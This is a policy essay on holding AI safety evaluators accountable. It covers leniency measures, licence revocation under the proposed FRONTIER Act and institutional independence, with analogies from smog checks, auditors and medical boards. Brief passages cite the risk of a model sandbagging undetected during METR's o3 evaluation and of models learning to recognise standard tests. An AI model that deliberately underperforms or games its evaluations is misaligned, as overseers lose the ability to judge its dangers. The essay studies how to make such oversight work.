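This hurt honest garages as well, because every garage's score depends on the state average. As some garages inflated their failure rates, the average rose and others fell below 75% of it without changing anything. The bureau lowered the threshold to 50%, effective July 2022, after checking that garages it trusted scored comfortably above that level. The lower threshold protected honest garages but also left more room for leniency.

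Garages had found other weaknesses. A garage with a poor inspector could remove that person from its official list, leave STAR and rejoin later. An operator could also open a new garage with new inspectors, leaving no record to examine. The Bureau of Automotive Repair's *STAR program Updates* lists the remedies. A garage that withdraws must now wait six months to reapply, and a garage without a score can join only if it has an inspector who scores at least 0.40.

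The follow-up score catches some fraud that the quarterly measures miss, such as connecting the test equipment to a different, cleaner car. But needless failures may still inflate it. The formula adjusts for a car's first result at the earlier inspection, so a sound car that an inspector failed for no reason would be compared with cars that had real faults. It would probably do better than they did at the next test and so raise the inspector's score.

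### Medicare's disparity rate

American hospitals must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay them. Most satisfy this requirement by hiring a private accreditor that the government has approved. To find out whether accreditors overlook serious problems, Medicare has traditionally sent state inspectors to survey a sample of the same hospitals again. These repeat surveys have usually had to take place within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, according to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*.

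The resulting disparity rate is the number of re-surveyed hospitals where the second team found a serious deficiency and the accreditor reported nothing comparable, divided by the total number of re-surveys. *Proportion of Deemed Facilities Receiving Validation Surveys*, published by the Joint Commission, which is itself an accreditor, explains the denominator.

This denominator brings back the problem of safer clients. Suppose the government re-surveys 100 hospitals from each of two accreditors:

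| | Accreditor A | Accreditor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with serious deficiencies | 10 | 40 |
| Deficient hospitals the accreditor missed | 8 | 16 |
| Disparity rate | 8% | 16% |
| Share of deficient hospitals missed | 80% | 40% |

Accreditor A has the better disparity rate but misses four out of five deficient hospitals. To measure how well an evaluator finds problems, an authority should divide the number of problem cases the evaluator missed by the total number of problem cases, even though this leaves fewer cases to count.

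The choice of denominator makes a large difference to an evaluator's measured miss rate. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office reviewed re-surveys of 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies at 157, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123, which was 25% of all the re-surveyed hospitals but 78% of the deficient ones.

Medicare's regulations used to require a formal review of any accreditor whose disparity rate reached 20%. An accreditor could have missed every deficient hospital and stayed below 20% if fewer than 20% of its hospitals were deficient. The later rules have no fixed trigger, and officials consider the rate along with other evidence.

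Accreditors pay attention to the measure. DNV advertised that its rate for acute care hospitals in 2018 was 43.5% lower than its major competitor's. It would have had little reason to mention this unless some hospitals valued an accreditor with a reputation for accuracy. But the lower rate doesn't establish that DNV was better at finding problems, because its hospitals may have had fewer of them.

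The system has not improved steadily. HFM Magazine's *CMS to restart its validation redesign pilot for 2022* reports that the overall hospital rate fell by 5% in one annual report, while the rates for psychiatric hospitals and small rural hospitals rose by 7% and 5%. Accreditors most often missed problems with buildings, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. A missing fire door was probably missing on the first visit too, but a lapse in infection control may have begun in the weeks between the two surveys, in which case the accreditor would be blamed for missing a problem that didn't exist when it visited.

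Medicare has tried to remove this uncertainty by sending observers along on the accreditor's own survey, a method described in AHA's *CMS posts compliance survey data, tests streamlined validation process* (2018). Both teams see the hospital on the same day, and the hospital goes through only one inspection. But the accreditors know they are being watched, and they may be less careful on an ordinary visit.

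A February 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have redefined the rate and used separate measures for process and outcome. It would also have required accreditors with unacceptable scores to submit a public correction plan. Publication is currently slow. The memo on the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* from CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, is dated September 2025.

### Too few models to compare

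California recorded 11.3 million first tests in 2025, while an AI authority might see only eight evaluations a year. An evaluator that carried out two a year would need more than 30 years to reach the 65 cases in the earlier table. By then, its staff and methods would have changed completely.

The authority would also struggle to decide which cases are similar. A new AI model may be the first with a particular ability, so there would be no established failure rate for models like it. If the authority based the expected rate on the evaluators' own verdicts, it couldn't detect leniency that they all share. California can detect shared leniency because state employees test cars at the roadside. To do the same for AI, the authority would need its own re-tests or known-answer tests.

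Letting developers choose their evaluator distorts the comparison further. A developer with a risky model has a reason to seek out a lenient evaluator. The models that evaluator receives are then riskier than they appear, which makes its ratio look better than it should. A developer with an especially safe model might hire a strict evaluator to prove it, and the strict evaluator would then fail very few models and look lenient. Random assignment would largely solve this, because each evaluator would eventually get a comparable mix of models.

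### Unequal access and time

An honest AI evaluator can look lenient because a developer didn't let it do the work properly. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. With black-box access, the most limited form, an evaluator can only send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, the fullest form, it can also examine the model's internal activity and retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

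More access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning misses. More time lets them design tests for the particular model and repeat those that go wrong. Some evaluators get over 20 working days, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Limited access could severely distort a leniency measure. Suppose 25% of models deserve to fail, and an honest evaluator detects all of them with full access but only half with limited access. With limited access, it will fail 12.5% of models on average. If it evaluates 20 models, its chance of failing no more than one is 2.4% with full access and 27% with limited access. An authority that compared it with evaluators that have full access would be about 11 times as likely to find its results suspicious, although the developers caused the difference by limiting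 access.

The authority could compare evaluators only with others that had similar access and time. This would be fairer, but it would split an already tiny number of cases into smaller groups. It might also excuse an evaluator that agreed to poor access to win the contract. The authority therefore needs to know what the evaluator asked for as well as what it received. A low failure rate should count against an evaluator that never asked for more access or time, but not against one whose reasonable request the developer refused.

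Evaluators can protect themselves by stating what their tests couldn't detect. Uuk cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, which warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have deliberately performed badly without METR noticing. If somebody later discovered that o3 had done so, it would be unfair to treat METR's report as a false pass. But an authority shouldn't accept a long list of warnings attached to every verdict, and an evaluator that can't support a pass should withhold one.

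### What an authority could count instead

Catastrophes are too rare to expose most models that were wrongly passed, so an authority could count near misses, such as a model giving someone part of a recipe for a weapon before the developer intervened. Suppose models with similar abilities and a similar number of users have two serious incidents a year on average. If incidents are independent, a model would have six or more in a year by chance only about 1.7% of the time. An evaluator that had described such a model as especially safe should have to justify that assessment.

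Incidents are seldom independent because one flaw can cause dozens of them, so the authority should count distinct causes. It also has to consider how hard each developer looks for incidents. Otherwise, evaluators would look more lenient when the developers they evaluate monitor more closely and find more incidents.

Dangerous abilities that someone discovers after a model passes are closer to California's follow-up score. If an evaluator concludes that a model can't plan a certain kind of cyberattack and a researcher gets it to do so a month later, the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. But popular models attract more researchers, so their evaluators' work is checked more thoroughly. A later success may also depend on a new technique or a much larger budget.

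Evaluators could make these follow-ups more informative by giving probabilities. The authority might ask an evaluator to estimate, for each of 50 dangerous tasks, the chance that anyone will get a model to complete it within six months on a specified budget. If the evaluator puts each chance at 10% and its estimates are accurate, about five tasks should be completed. Ten or more would be completed only about 2.5% of the time if the tasks were independent. Related tasks often succeed or fail together, so ten completions would be weaker evidence of leniency than if the tasks were independent. The authority would have to choose the tasks, because evaluators could otherwise pick ones whose outcome was obvious.

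The most promising substitute is to have two evaluators judge the same model. Differences between clients then don't affect the comparison, as when state and federal examiners took turns at the same banks. Only disagreements show which evaluator is more lenient. If two equally strict evaluators disagree on eight independent questions, each should be more lenient on about four. The chance that one particular evaluator would be more lenient on all eight is 1 in 256. Evaluators could produce that many disagreements from a few models by answering a list of specific questions about each one.

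For the comparison to be fair, both evaluators need the same access and time, and neither should see the other's findings before finishing. Even then, the result shows only which one is more lenient. The stricter evaluator may be raising false alarms, or both may be missing the same danger. To find out, a third team would have to re-test the findings the evaluators disagreed on and some of those they agreed on.

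### Failures issued for show

If an AI authority rewarded evaluators for failing models, the evaluators could copy California's inspectors. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a lenient evaluator could report several minor failures, accept easy fixes and approve everything within three weeks. This would make its record look tough at almost no loss to its client.

The authority should judge the evaluator's final opinion as well as its first report, and give more weight to serious findings than to trivial ones. It should also re-test some of the failures the evaluator reports. If these repeatedly turn out to be baseless, a high failure rate does not show that the evaluator is strict.

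An evaluator with a poor record might also close and reopen under another name. California addressed this problem by scoring inspectors as well as garages, and an AI authority could likewise score lead assessors. Each would lead too few evaluations for a reliable score, but their records would still show when a new organisation was using the same team.

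## Revoking an evaluator's licence

A poor record matters to an evaluator only if the licensing authority acts on it. The most severe action is to revoke the licence, which ends the evaluator's business with every developer that must hire a licensed evaluator. If revocation is easy, the authority can remove a lenient evaluator before it does much harm, but it can also remove a strict one that developers dislike.

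| Choice | Makes revocation easier | Makes revocation harder |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model the evaluator passed turns out to be unsafe | The evaluator was careless or dishonest |
| Burden of proof | The evaluator must justify its work | The authority must prove a fault |
| Lesser steps | The authority may revoke at once | It must first try warnings, limits or suspension |
| Appeal | The evaluator stops work during the appeal | It keeps working until the appeal ends |
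| Existing verdicts | They lapse with the licence | They stand until the next report is due |

Even if the rules make revocation easy, an authority with no milder sanction may let a mediocre evaluator keep operating because closing it seems excessive.

### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act expect a lot from revocation. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the threat of losing the licence a "stark binary incentive" to do rigorous work. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, praises the power to revoke a licence when an IVO's work fails in practice.

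Under section 3(c) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary must write rules that require revocation after any of six findings:

1. The plan that the IVO submitted for its licence is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
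4. Models it verified fail, or have failed, to achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation. This finding has an exception.
5. New technology has made its methods obsolete.
6. It has failed to comply with its obligations under section 5.

The sixth finding doesn't require the breach to be serious. On a literal reading, an IVO that sent a supplementary report one day late would lose its licence.

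The fifth ground for revocation, obsolete methods, could remove every IVO at once. If a new generation of models learned to recognise all the usual tests, every evaluator's methods might become obsolete in the same month, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke all the licences just when developers most needed checking. Ordering evaluators to update their methods would make more sense.

The bill also calls for rules on "corrective action or loss of license", so the Under Secretary could probably add warnings and orders to improve. But these measures couldn't replace revocation after one of the six findings. An Under Secretary who thought revocation too harsh could avoid it only by not making the finding, and the evaluator's record would then show no problem.

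### Leniency or bad luck

Only the fourth finding directly concerns whether an IVO's verdicts were right. To use the exception, the IVO must show that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, that the model failed because the developer didn't carry out the fix, and that no deficiency in the IVO's own work contributed to the failure.

The Under Secretary can revoke an IVO's licence before a catastrophe happens. A catastrophe wouldn't by itself prove that the IVO had been wrong, because a model whose expected benefits outweigh its risks could still cause a disaster through bad luck.

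The revocation rule punishes an evaluator that looked carefully and missed something. Suppose a researcher invents a new way to extract advice on weapons from a model a year after an IVO passed it, and the Under Secretary decides that the model never met the standard. The IVO can't show that it reported a weakness nobody knew about, and the exception makes no allowance for careful work. The IVO's best argument would be that the bill counts only "foreseeable" risks, but almost any risk can seem foreseeable after the event.

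Even good evaluators will sometimes miss a weakness that later comes to light. If each report has a 2% chance of such a miss, an IVO that writes two reports a year for one client has a 33% chance of at least one miss in ten years. An equally good IVO that writes two reports a year for each of four clients has an 80% chance. Applied literally, the rule would tend to close the most experienced evaluators.

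Punishing honest mistakes also weakens the incentive to be honest. The earlier condition assumed that an honest evaluator always keeps its licence. If *p* is the chance that a lenient evaluator is punished and *q* is the chance that an honest one is, honesty pays only when:

(*p* − *q*) × (*V* + *F*) ≥ *b*

If a licence is worth 40 million, a client is worth 8 million and there is no fine, *p* has to exceed *q* by at least 20 percentage points to deter leniency. If the authority revokes the licences of 30% of lenient evaluators and 15% of honest ones, the gap is only 15 points and leniency pays. Letting evaluators defend themselves by showing that they worked carefully would reduce *q*, and could restore the incentive to be honest even if the authority caught no more lenient evaluators.

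### Defensive warnings

The exception protects an IVO that mentioned the relevant weakness, so every IVO has a reason to mention as many as it can. A report with 60 warnings would protect the IVO better than one with only the three that matter, but would be much less useful to the developer.

An IVO could also recommend a fix so expensive that the developer is sure to refuse it, then blame the developer if the model later failed. This might suit both of them, because the bill sets no penalty for refusing a recommendation. The IVO would keep its licence and the developer would keep selling the model, but the danger would remain. The worry is realistic, because bond ratings became harsher but no more accurate after Dodd–Frank increased the rating agencies' legal risks.

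The bill limits this tactic. The IVO must sign an opinion on the developer's planned corrections, so an IVO that accepts a partial fix can't easily claim later that it insisted on more. The Under Secretary could limit the tactic further by requiring IVOs to rank the weaknesses they report and estimate how likely each is to lead to a catastrophe. An IVO would then get little credit for listing the weakness that caused a catastrophe if it had put the chance of that at 1 in a million.

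The exception may also discourage evaluators from correcting their own mistakes. An IVO that realises it passed an unsafe model must admit this in a supplementary report. But that report is evidence that the model was failing while the IVO approved it, and the IVO can't blame the developer for ignoring a fix that nobody had yet recommended. The IVO could therefore lose its licence for reporting its mistake. Keeping quiet would break the rules, but the Under Secretary might never find out. The rules should protect an evaluator that promptly corrects an honest mistake, provided its records show competent work.

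### Hearings and lawsuits

For the fourth finding, the Under Secretary first has to conclude that the models failed. The burden then moves to the IVO, which is reasonable because the IVO has the test records.

The bill gives developers more protection than evaluators. If the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against a model, the developer can apply for a hearing, see the information behind the order and get a decision within 30 days. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The bill doesn't set out any hearing or appeal for an IVO that is losing its licence, but general federal law provides some protection. An agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking the licence, except in cases of wilful misconduct or when public safety requires faster action. The holder can also challenge the decision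 in court.

A strict evaluator may need these protections most. An Under Secretary close to the developers could shut it down on the pretext that its methods are obsolete.

The licence matters so much because the bill exposes an IVO to no fines and almost no lawsuits. An IVO loses its immunity only for wilful misconduct, and one that followed section 5 and all the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations can't be guilty of that as a matter of law. Victims also can't demand an IVO's internal documents, which may contain the only proof of misconduct, until the IVO has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

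Revocation wouldn't end this immunity for past work, because the immunity depends on whether the IVO had a licence when it made the assessment. Prosecutors could still charge staff who knowingly lied to the Under Secretary, since lying to a federal agency is a crime. But an evaluator can be lenient without lying, by choosing easy tests and reporting the results truthfully.

### Two slow removals

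BF Borgers was a small audit firm in Colorado. The PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022) reported that inspectors had found eight of nine audits deficient in 2019 and all ten deficient in 2021. Over the same period, the firm's listed clients increased from 80 to 168. One partner was responsible for 147 audits, which would allow less than 14 hours for each in a 2,000-hour working year.

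Anyone could look up the deficiency rates, although the law kept the PCAOB's criticism of the partner's workload private for at least a year. There were other public warnings. In 2022 the PCAOB banned one of the firm's audit directors for two years, and in December 2023 Canada's regulator stopped the firm from taking new clients there, according to Beyoud, White and Iacone (2024), in *Accounting Firm For Trump Media Has Audit Deficiency History*. Companies kept hiring the firm, which dominated the rankings for new clients in 2021, according to Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*. Some may not have known its record, and others may have wanted an undemanding auditor.

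On 3 May 2024 the SEC (2024) permanently suspended the firm and its owner, with immediate effect, and fined them $14 million. It found that staff had copied old audit papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. More than four years had passed since the 2019 inspection, and in that time the firm's work had gone into more than 1,500 company filings. At least three-quarters of those filings relied on audits or reviews that broke the PCAOB's standards.

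The clients had to find another auditor quickly. According to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), a new auditor would have to re-audit every past year included in a new annual report. Companies didn't automatically have to amend old filings. Some got extra time for their next quarterly report (*SEC Provides 30-Day Extension for Certain BF Borgers Audit Clients*, 2024). The largest client, Trump Media, had a new auditor within days. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor’s End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024) reported that the search was much harder for hundreds of smaller companies because their past accounts were now suspect.

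Removing the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) took longer. American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges that a recognised accreditor has approved. ACICS was a private accreditor that approved many for-profit colleges. It continued to approve two of the largest, Corinthian Colleges and ITT Tech, despite widespread findings of fraud, according to BestColleges' *Education Dept. Drops Embattled College Accreditor ACICS*. Both had closed by the end of 2016.

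In 2016 the U.S. Department of Education withdrew its recognition of the accreditor ACICS, which then oversaw 237 institutions with about 361,000 students, according to Higher Ed Dive. The department's *Termination of the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools* describes what followed. ACICS sued, and in March 2018 a federal judge sent the decision back to the department to consider more evidence. Betsy DeVos, the education secretary in a new administration, restored recognition later that year. Department staff recommended removing it again in January 2021, and the department made its final decision to do so in August 2022, nearly six years after the first decision.

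In the meantime, ACICS had accredited Reagan National University in South Dakota. Inside Higher Ed reported that a USA Today investigation in 2020 found the university had no faculty, staff or classrooms.

Most of ACICS's clients had left by August 2022, when it accredited only 27 colleges with 3,800 students (Ferguson, 2022). Those colleges had 18 months to find another accreditor. According to Inside Higher Ed, they could keep their federal funding during that time, but could enrol new students only if the students would finish before it ended. ACICS (2022) denied that it had broken the rules but decided to dissolve.

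The court case shows that a rushed decision can take years to repair, so an authority should assemble its evidence carefully even when an evaluator is plainly bad. An AI authority would also need a transition much shorter than 18 months, because a developer could release several new models in that time.

### Restricting part of a licence

The SEC has sometimes stopped a credit rating agency from rating one type of borrower or security while letting it continue with the rest.

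Egan-Jones is a small credit rating agency traditionally paid by investors. When it applied in 2008 to become a registered rater of governments and asset-backed securities, it claimed to have already issued about 200 such ratings, but it had issued none. The SEC brought a case in April 2012 and settled it in January 2013. The settlement barred Egan-Jones from acting as a registered rater in those two categories for at least 18 months, but it kept rating companies, so most of its subscribers noticed little difference. There is also little evidence that the false claim harmed investors in the four and a half years before the settlement.

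The timing still attracted suspicion because Egan-Jones had lowered its rating of the US government in 2011 and lowered it again less than three weeks before the SEC brought the case. No evidence of retaliation has emerged, and the false claim was a good reason to act. But an authority that punishes an unusually strict evaluator will face the same suspicion unless it publishes its reasons and allows an independent appeal.

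S&P's case concerned securities backed by commercial mortgages. In July 2011 the agency withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion deal after finding inconsistencies in its calculations. Investors were already relying on other ratings that used the more lenient method. The SEC took until January 2015 to bar S&P from rating the main type of these securities for one year. Issuers could easily use another agency. S&P also paid $77 million to the SEC and two states, about 1.5% of its parent company's 2014 revenue.

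The SEC could impose this ban without much disruption because it left the rest of S&P's large business alone, but S&P's small loss also limited the deterrent. AI evaluation also divides naturally into areas, so an authority could license evaluators separately for biological, cyber and other tests, then withdraw permission only where the work was poor. The FRONTIER Act, however, has a single licence for everything an IVO does.

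### Breast implants and the shortage of certifiers

In the European Union, manufacturers of medical devices choose and pay the private certifiers that approve their devices on behalf of governments. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, from 1997. PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone.

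American inspectors found serious faults at PIP's factory in 2000, and French surgeons later reported unusual numbers of ruptures. TÜV Rheinland normally announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered it in March 2010. By then, at least 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it too, and remained an approved certifier. A Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence in 2021.

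The scandal led officials from the European Commission and several countries to begin joint inspections of all the certifiers in 2013. Some certifiers had to stop issuing certificates temporarily or stop certifying certain types of device, and others left the business. Their number fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60. A stricter law passed in 2017 then made every certifier apply again, and by June 2019 only two had qualified.

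Manufacturers couldn't get new certificates in time, so the EU repeatedly postponed its deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028. Devices approved under the old, weaker system therefore stayed on sale years longer than planned. Raising standards for evaluators can keep weak approvals in force if too few evaluators are left to do the new assessments.

### When the authority can't afford to close one

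Arthur Andersen was one of five giant audit firms in 2001. In June 2001 it paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company that had greatly overstated its profits. Enron, another Andersen client, collapsed six months later. In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents, and a jury convicted it in June. Andersen stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August.

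Many of Andersen's clients had left before the trial, so the charge alone caused most of the damage. Over 2,000 listed companies needed a new auditor, and most of the large ones went to the four remaining big audit firms. Few of Andersen's roughly 28,000 US employees had ever worked on Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had no business left.

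That same year, KPMG admitted selling tax shelters that had created at least $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if KPMG paid $456 million, gave up part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. They prosecuted individuals instead, but a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because the government had pressed KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. KPMG also kept its licence after the later scandal over leaked inspection lists.

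Closing KPMG would have left three giant audit firms. A multinational often can't hire one of them as its auditor because it already uses that firm for consulting, so it might have had only one or two to choose from. Prosecutors had good reason to be cautious, but the four giant firms, including KPMG, could reasonably conclude that no authority would close any of them. BF Borgers, a small firm with 369 clients, lost its right to practise in a day because other small firms could take on its clients.

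Licensed AI evaluation would probably begin with even fewer firms. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, warned that the market envisaged in the FRONTIER Act would take years to set up. If evaluators are of equal size and fully occupied, closing one of two leaves the other with twice the work. Closing one of three gives each remaining firm 50% more work, and closing one of five gives each 25% more.

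The bill makes the problem worse because it gives no extra time to a very large developer whose IVO has just lost its licence. Such developers must have a licensed IVO or face penalties of up to $1 million a day, so revoking a single licence could put two or three of them in breach. The Attorney General could decline to seek penalties, and the Under Secretary might be able to allow time by regulation, but the developers would still have a strong reason to lobby for their evaluator to keep its licence.

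### Sanctions that an authority could use

A ban on new clients punishes an evaluator while letting its existing clients stay. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator banned EY from taking new listed and financial clients for two years over its audits of Wirecard, a payments company that had collapsed in 2020. EY kept its existing clients. Suspending existing work is a harsher penalty, and even a short suspension can put a firm out of business. In 2006 Japan suspended the large audit firm ChuoAoyama from most company audits for two months. Many clients left, and the firm closed the next year after a further accounting scandal.

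A ban on new clients would be a weak threat in AI, because there are so few frontier developers who could become clients. An authority could instead stop the evaluator from renewing its contract with the developer it had favoured. The evaluator would then lose the fees that had tempted it to be lenient, and only one developer would need a new evaluator.

The authority could also ban the people responsible. The threat of a ban is credible even when there are few evaluators, and it affects managers who might otherwise keep their savings and move to another organisation. But a ban works only if the leniency came from those people. The PCAOB's ban on one director at BF Borgers evidently didn't reform the firm. In an evaluator with 20 staff, banning three senior people might have the same effect as closing it. The FRONTIER Act doesn't expressly let the Under Secretary ban anyone.

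Neither sanction is enough for an evaluator that is dishonest throughout. The authority can credibly threaten to close such an evaluator only if others have the trained staff, secure computers and spare time to take over its work. If five equal evaluators each cost $20 million a year to run, giving each 25% more capacity would cost about $25 million a year in total. A common fund could pay for this, and the evaluators could use the spare time for re-tests until one of them had to be replaced. The cost is small compared with the billions that very large developers spend, but the extra specialists may be harder to find than the money.

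If other evaluators have no spare capacity, an authority could put a temporary manager in charge of a failed evaluator, much as bank regulators do with failing banks. Developers would keep working with the staff who know their systems. The manager should have outsiders repeat the most important tests, since those staff may share the habits that caused the failure.

The authority also needs a rule for the reports that an evaluator leaves behind when it closes, and the FRONTIER Act doesn't provide one. The EU's medical device law offers a model. When a certifier loses its status, a certificate that it properly issued can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the device has no safety problem and another certifier takes responsibility for the device. The second certifier must complete its own assessment within 12 months of the first one losing its status.

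For AI, the deadlines should be set in weeks, and the new evaluator should start with the tests where a failure would be most dangerous. Until it finishes, the developer could keep its existing models in use but not release more capable ones based on the old reports. Any corrections the closed evaluator demanded should stay in force, because a lenient evaluator's criticisms are more likely to be right than its approvals.

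## Keeping the licensing authority independent

A licensing authority can defeat every safeguard described so far without breaking a rule. It can grant exceptions to a rotation limit, assign evaluators from a list of undemanding ones, order few re-tests, accept heavy redactions, or decide that the evidence against a lenient evaluator is not quite sufficient. Evaluators would soon learn how much leniency the authority tolerates.

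Developers and evaluators may want an undemanding authority, and so may politicians if a developer is a donor or a large employer. Politicians may also want an authority that harasses a company they dislike. Protecting the authority from one of these groups often leaves it exposed to another. American medical boards have some protection from politicians but little from doctors, while the PCAOB is better protected from auditors than from politicians.

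### How medical boards work

Every state has at least one medical board. The governor usually appoints its members, most of whom are doctors serving part-time. Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, collected data on 65 boards from 1993 to 2003. They found that outsiders did not hold a majority on any board, and held between 10% and 30% of the seats on most.

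Medical boards get most of their money from doctors' licence fees. This gives them their own income, but the state can still take some of it. By 2003, state governments were taxing the revenues of 22 of the 65 boards, up from 13 a decade earlier.

A case usually starts with a complaint from a patient, a hospital or another doctor. Staff dismiss complaints that fall outside the board's powers and investigate the rest, often with help from a medical consultant. The board can then close the case, negotiate a settlement or bring formal charges. Charges lead to a hearing, often before an administrative judge, but board members normally make the final decision. The doctor can challenge that decision in court. In an emergency, the board can suspend a doctor first and hold the hearing later.

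Few complaints lead to the loss of a licence. Pennsylvania's medical board, which also licenses some other health workers, closed about 18,400 cases from 2021 to 2025 and revoked 17 licences (Pennsylvania Department of State, 2026). Many complaints are trivial, so the low revocation rate doesn't by itself show that the board is lenient.

Patients can usually find a doctor's formal disciplinary record on the state medical board's website. Boards generally keep dismissed complaints confidential, so outsiders can't check whether a board should have acted. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database, records disciplinary actions from every state, restrictions imposed by hospitals, and malpractice payments, but the public can't see its entries on named doctors.

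Boards can see them, and the database will alert a board to anything new for $2.50 a year per doctor. A board that licenses 30,000 doctors could enrol them all for $75,000 a year. Yet 32 boards had enrolled no doctors in 2023, according to Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, published by the campaign group Public Citizen in October 2024.

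### Independent boards discipline more

Law and Hansen counted a medical board as independent if it could discipline doctors without consulting any other part of the state government. They followed each board over time as its status, staff or membership changed, rather than comparing states, whose doctors may differ. Independent boards took 1.66 more disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, an increase of 23.5% over the average. One more employee per 1,000 doctors brought 0.28 more actions.

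The share of outside members on a board made no detectable difference to how much it disciplined doctors. Doctors still ran the independent boards, and those boards punished more of their colleagues, which is hard to explain if doctors protect each other. Law and Hansen suggest that by the 1990s, malpractice lawsuits, insurers and public criticism had made doctors worry about their profession's reputation. An earlier study with a weaker method found that boards with more outsiders imposed more discipline from 1960 to 1977, when doctors faced less of this pressure.

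The study could estimate the effect of independence only from boards that changed status, and most never did. The clearest increase was in restrictions on doctors' licences, while the main analysis found no significant effect on the removal of licences. No board had a majority of outsiders, so the study can't be used to predict what one would do. It better supports hiring enough staff and letting them act without a minister's approval than adding one or two outsiders to a board.

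### What disciplinary rates can't show

Public Citizen's ranking counts only serious actions, such as revocations and suspensions, that clearly affect a doctor's ability to practise. From 2021 to 2023, boards took 0.81 serious actions a year per 1,000 doctors, 12% fewer than from 2019 to 2021. Of the 54 boards in the ranking, Ohio had the highest rate, at 1.82, and neighbouring Indiana had the lowest, at 0.17.

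Oshel and Steinbrook assume that doctors are about equally good in every state, and that any gap therefore comes from the boards. That is plausible for a gap as wide as the one between Ohio and Indiana, but they can't prove it. A low rate may mean that a state has good doctors, or that a strict board has already scared bad doctors into behaving better or leaving.

*Variations by state in physician disciplinary actions by US medical licensure boards* (Harris and Byhoff, 2017) found up to a fourfold difference between states in the rate of all disciplinary actions against doctors from 2010 to 2014. The Hospitalist reported that the malpractice climate and the supply of doctors didn't explain the difference. Harris said nobody knows the "right" rate of discipline, according to Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State*.

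A state's position also depends on what the researchers count. Delaware had one of the three highest rates in Harris and Byhoff's study but came 51st of 54 in Public Citizen's ranking, which covers later years and excludes minor actions. States with many serious actions in the earlier study didn't necessarily have many minor ones. Where actions are few, a small change in their number can also move a state many places. Wyoming rose from 37th to 13th in Public Citizen's ranking when its three-year total of serious actions went from eight to 17.

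Pennsylvania's main medical board may rank low because of a reporting problem. Public Citizen ranked it 52nd after finding 43 serious actions in the federal database from 2021 to 2023, with none in 2023. The state's own figures show 123 revocations, suspensions and surrendered licences in the same years, 33 of them in 2023. Some of these may concern other health workers or fall outside Public Citizen's definition of a serious action. But if all of them counted, the board's rate would be 0.73 instead of 0.26, which would put it near the middle of the ranking.

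A more convincing test compares a board's response with someone else's judgement of the same doctor. Hospitals and similar bodies had reported 933 doctors to the database as an immediate threat to health or safety. State boards had never acted against the licences of more than 400 of them (46%). Boards may have had good reasons in some of these cases, but probably not in all of them. Oshel and Steinbrook also found that 75% of doctors with at least five malpractice payments had never faced board action. This is weaker evidence, since insurers sometimes settle poor claims and patients sue surgeons more often than most other doctors.

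The same approach would suit an AI licensing authority. The number of licences it revoked would be a poor measure of its strictness, because there would be few evaluators and they might all be good. A much better measure would be how it responded each time a re-test contradicted an evaluator's report.

### Second chances and closed doors

Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended licensing board meetings, mainly in Tennessee, for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She describes boards that are strict about who enters a profession but repeatedly give second chances to existing members, including doctors who overprescribed opioids or sexually abused patients. She attributes this leniency more to sympathy than to corruption, because board members meet the colleague whose career is at stake but not the patients who might be harmed later.

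Her observations show how honest people can run a lenient board, though they can't establish how common this is across the country. There is little other research on board design. Allensworth and Gallagher note that earlier legal articles on medical discipline didn't address the question directly.

North Carolina's dental board is the best-known example of a profession keeping others out. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop, and most did. The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of illegally suppressing competition, and the board replied that antitrust law didn't apply to it because it was part of the state.

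In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that North Carolina's dental licensing board was not immune from federal antitrust law. A licensing board controlled by people who work in the profession has this immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not compete in the same market, and must review the substance of the board's decisions and have the power to overturn them.

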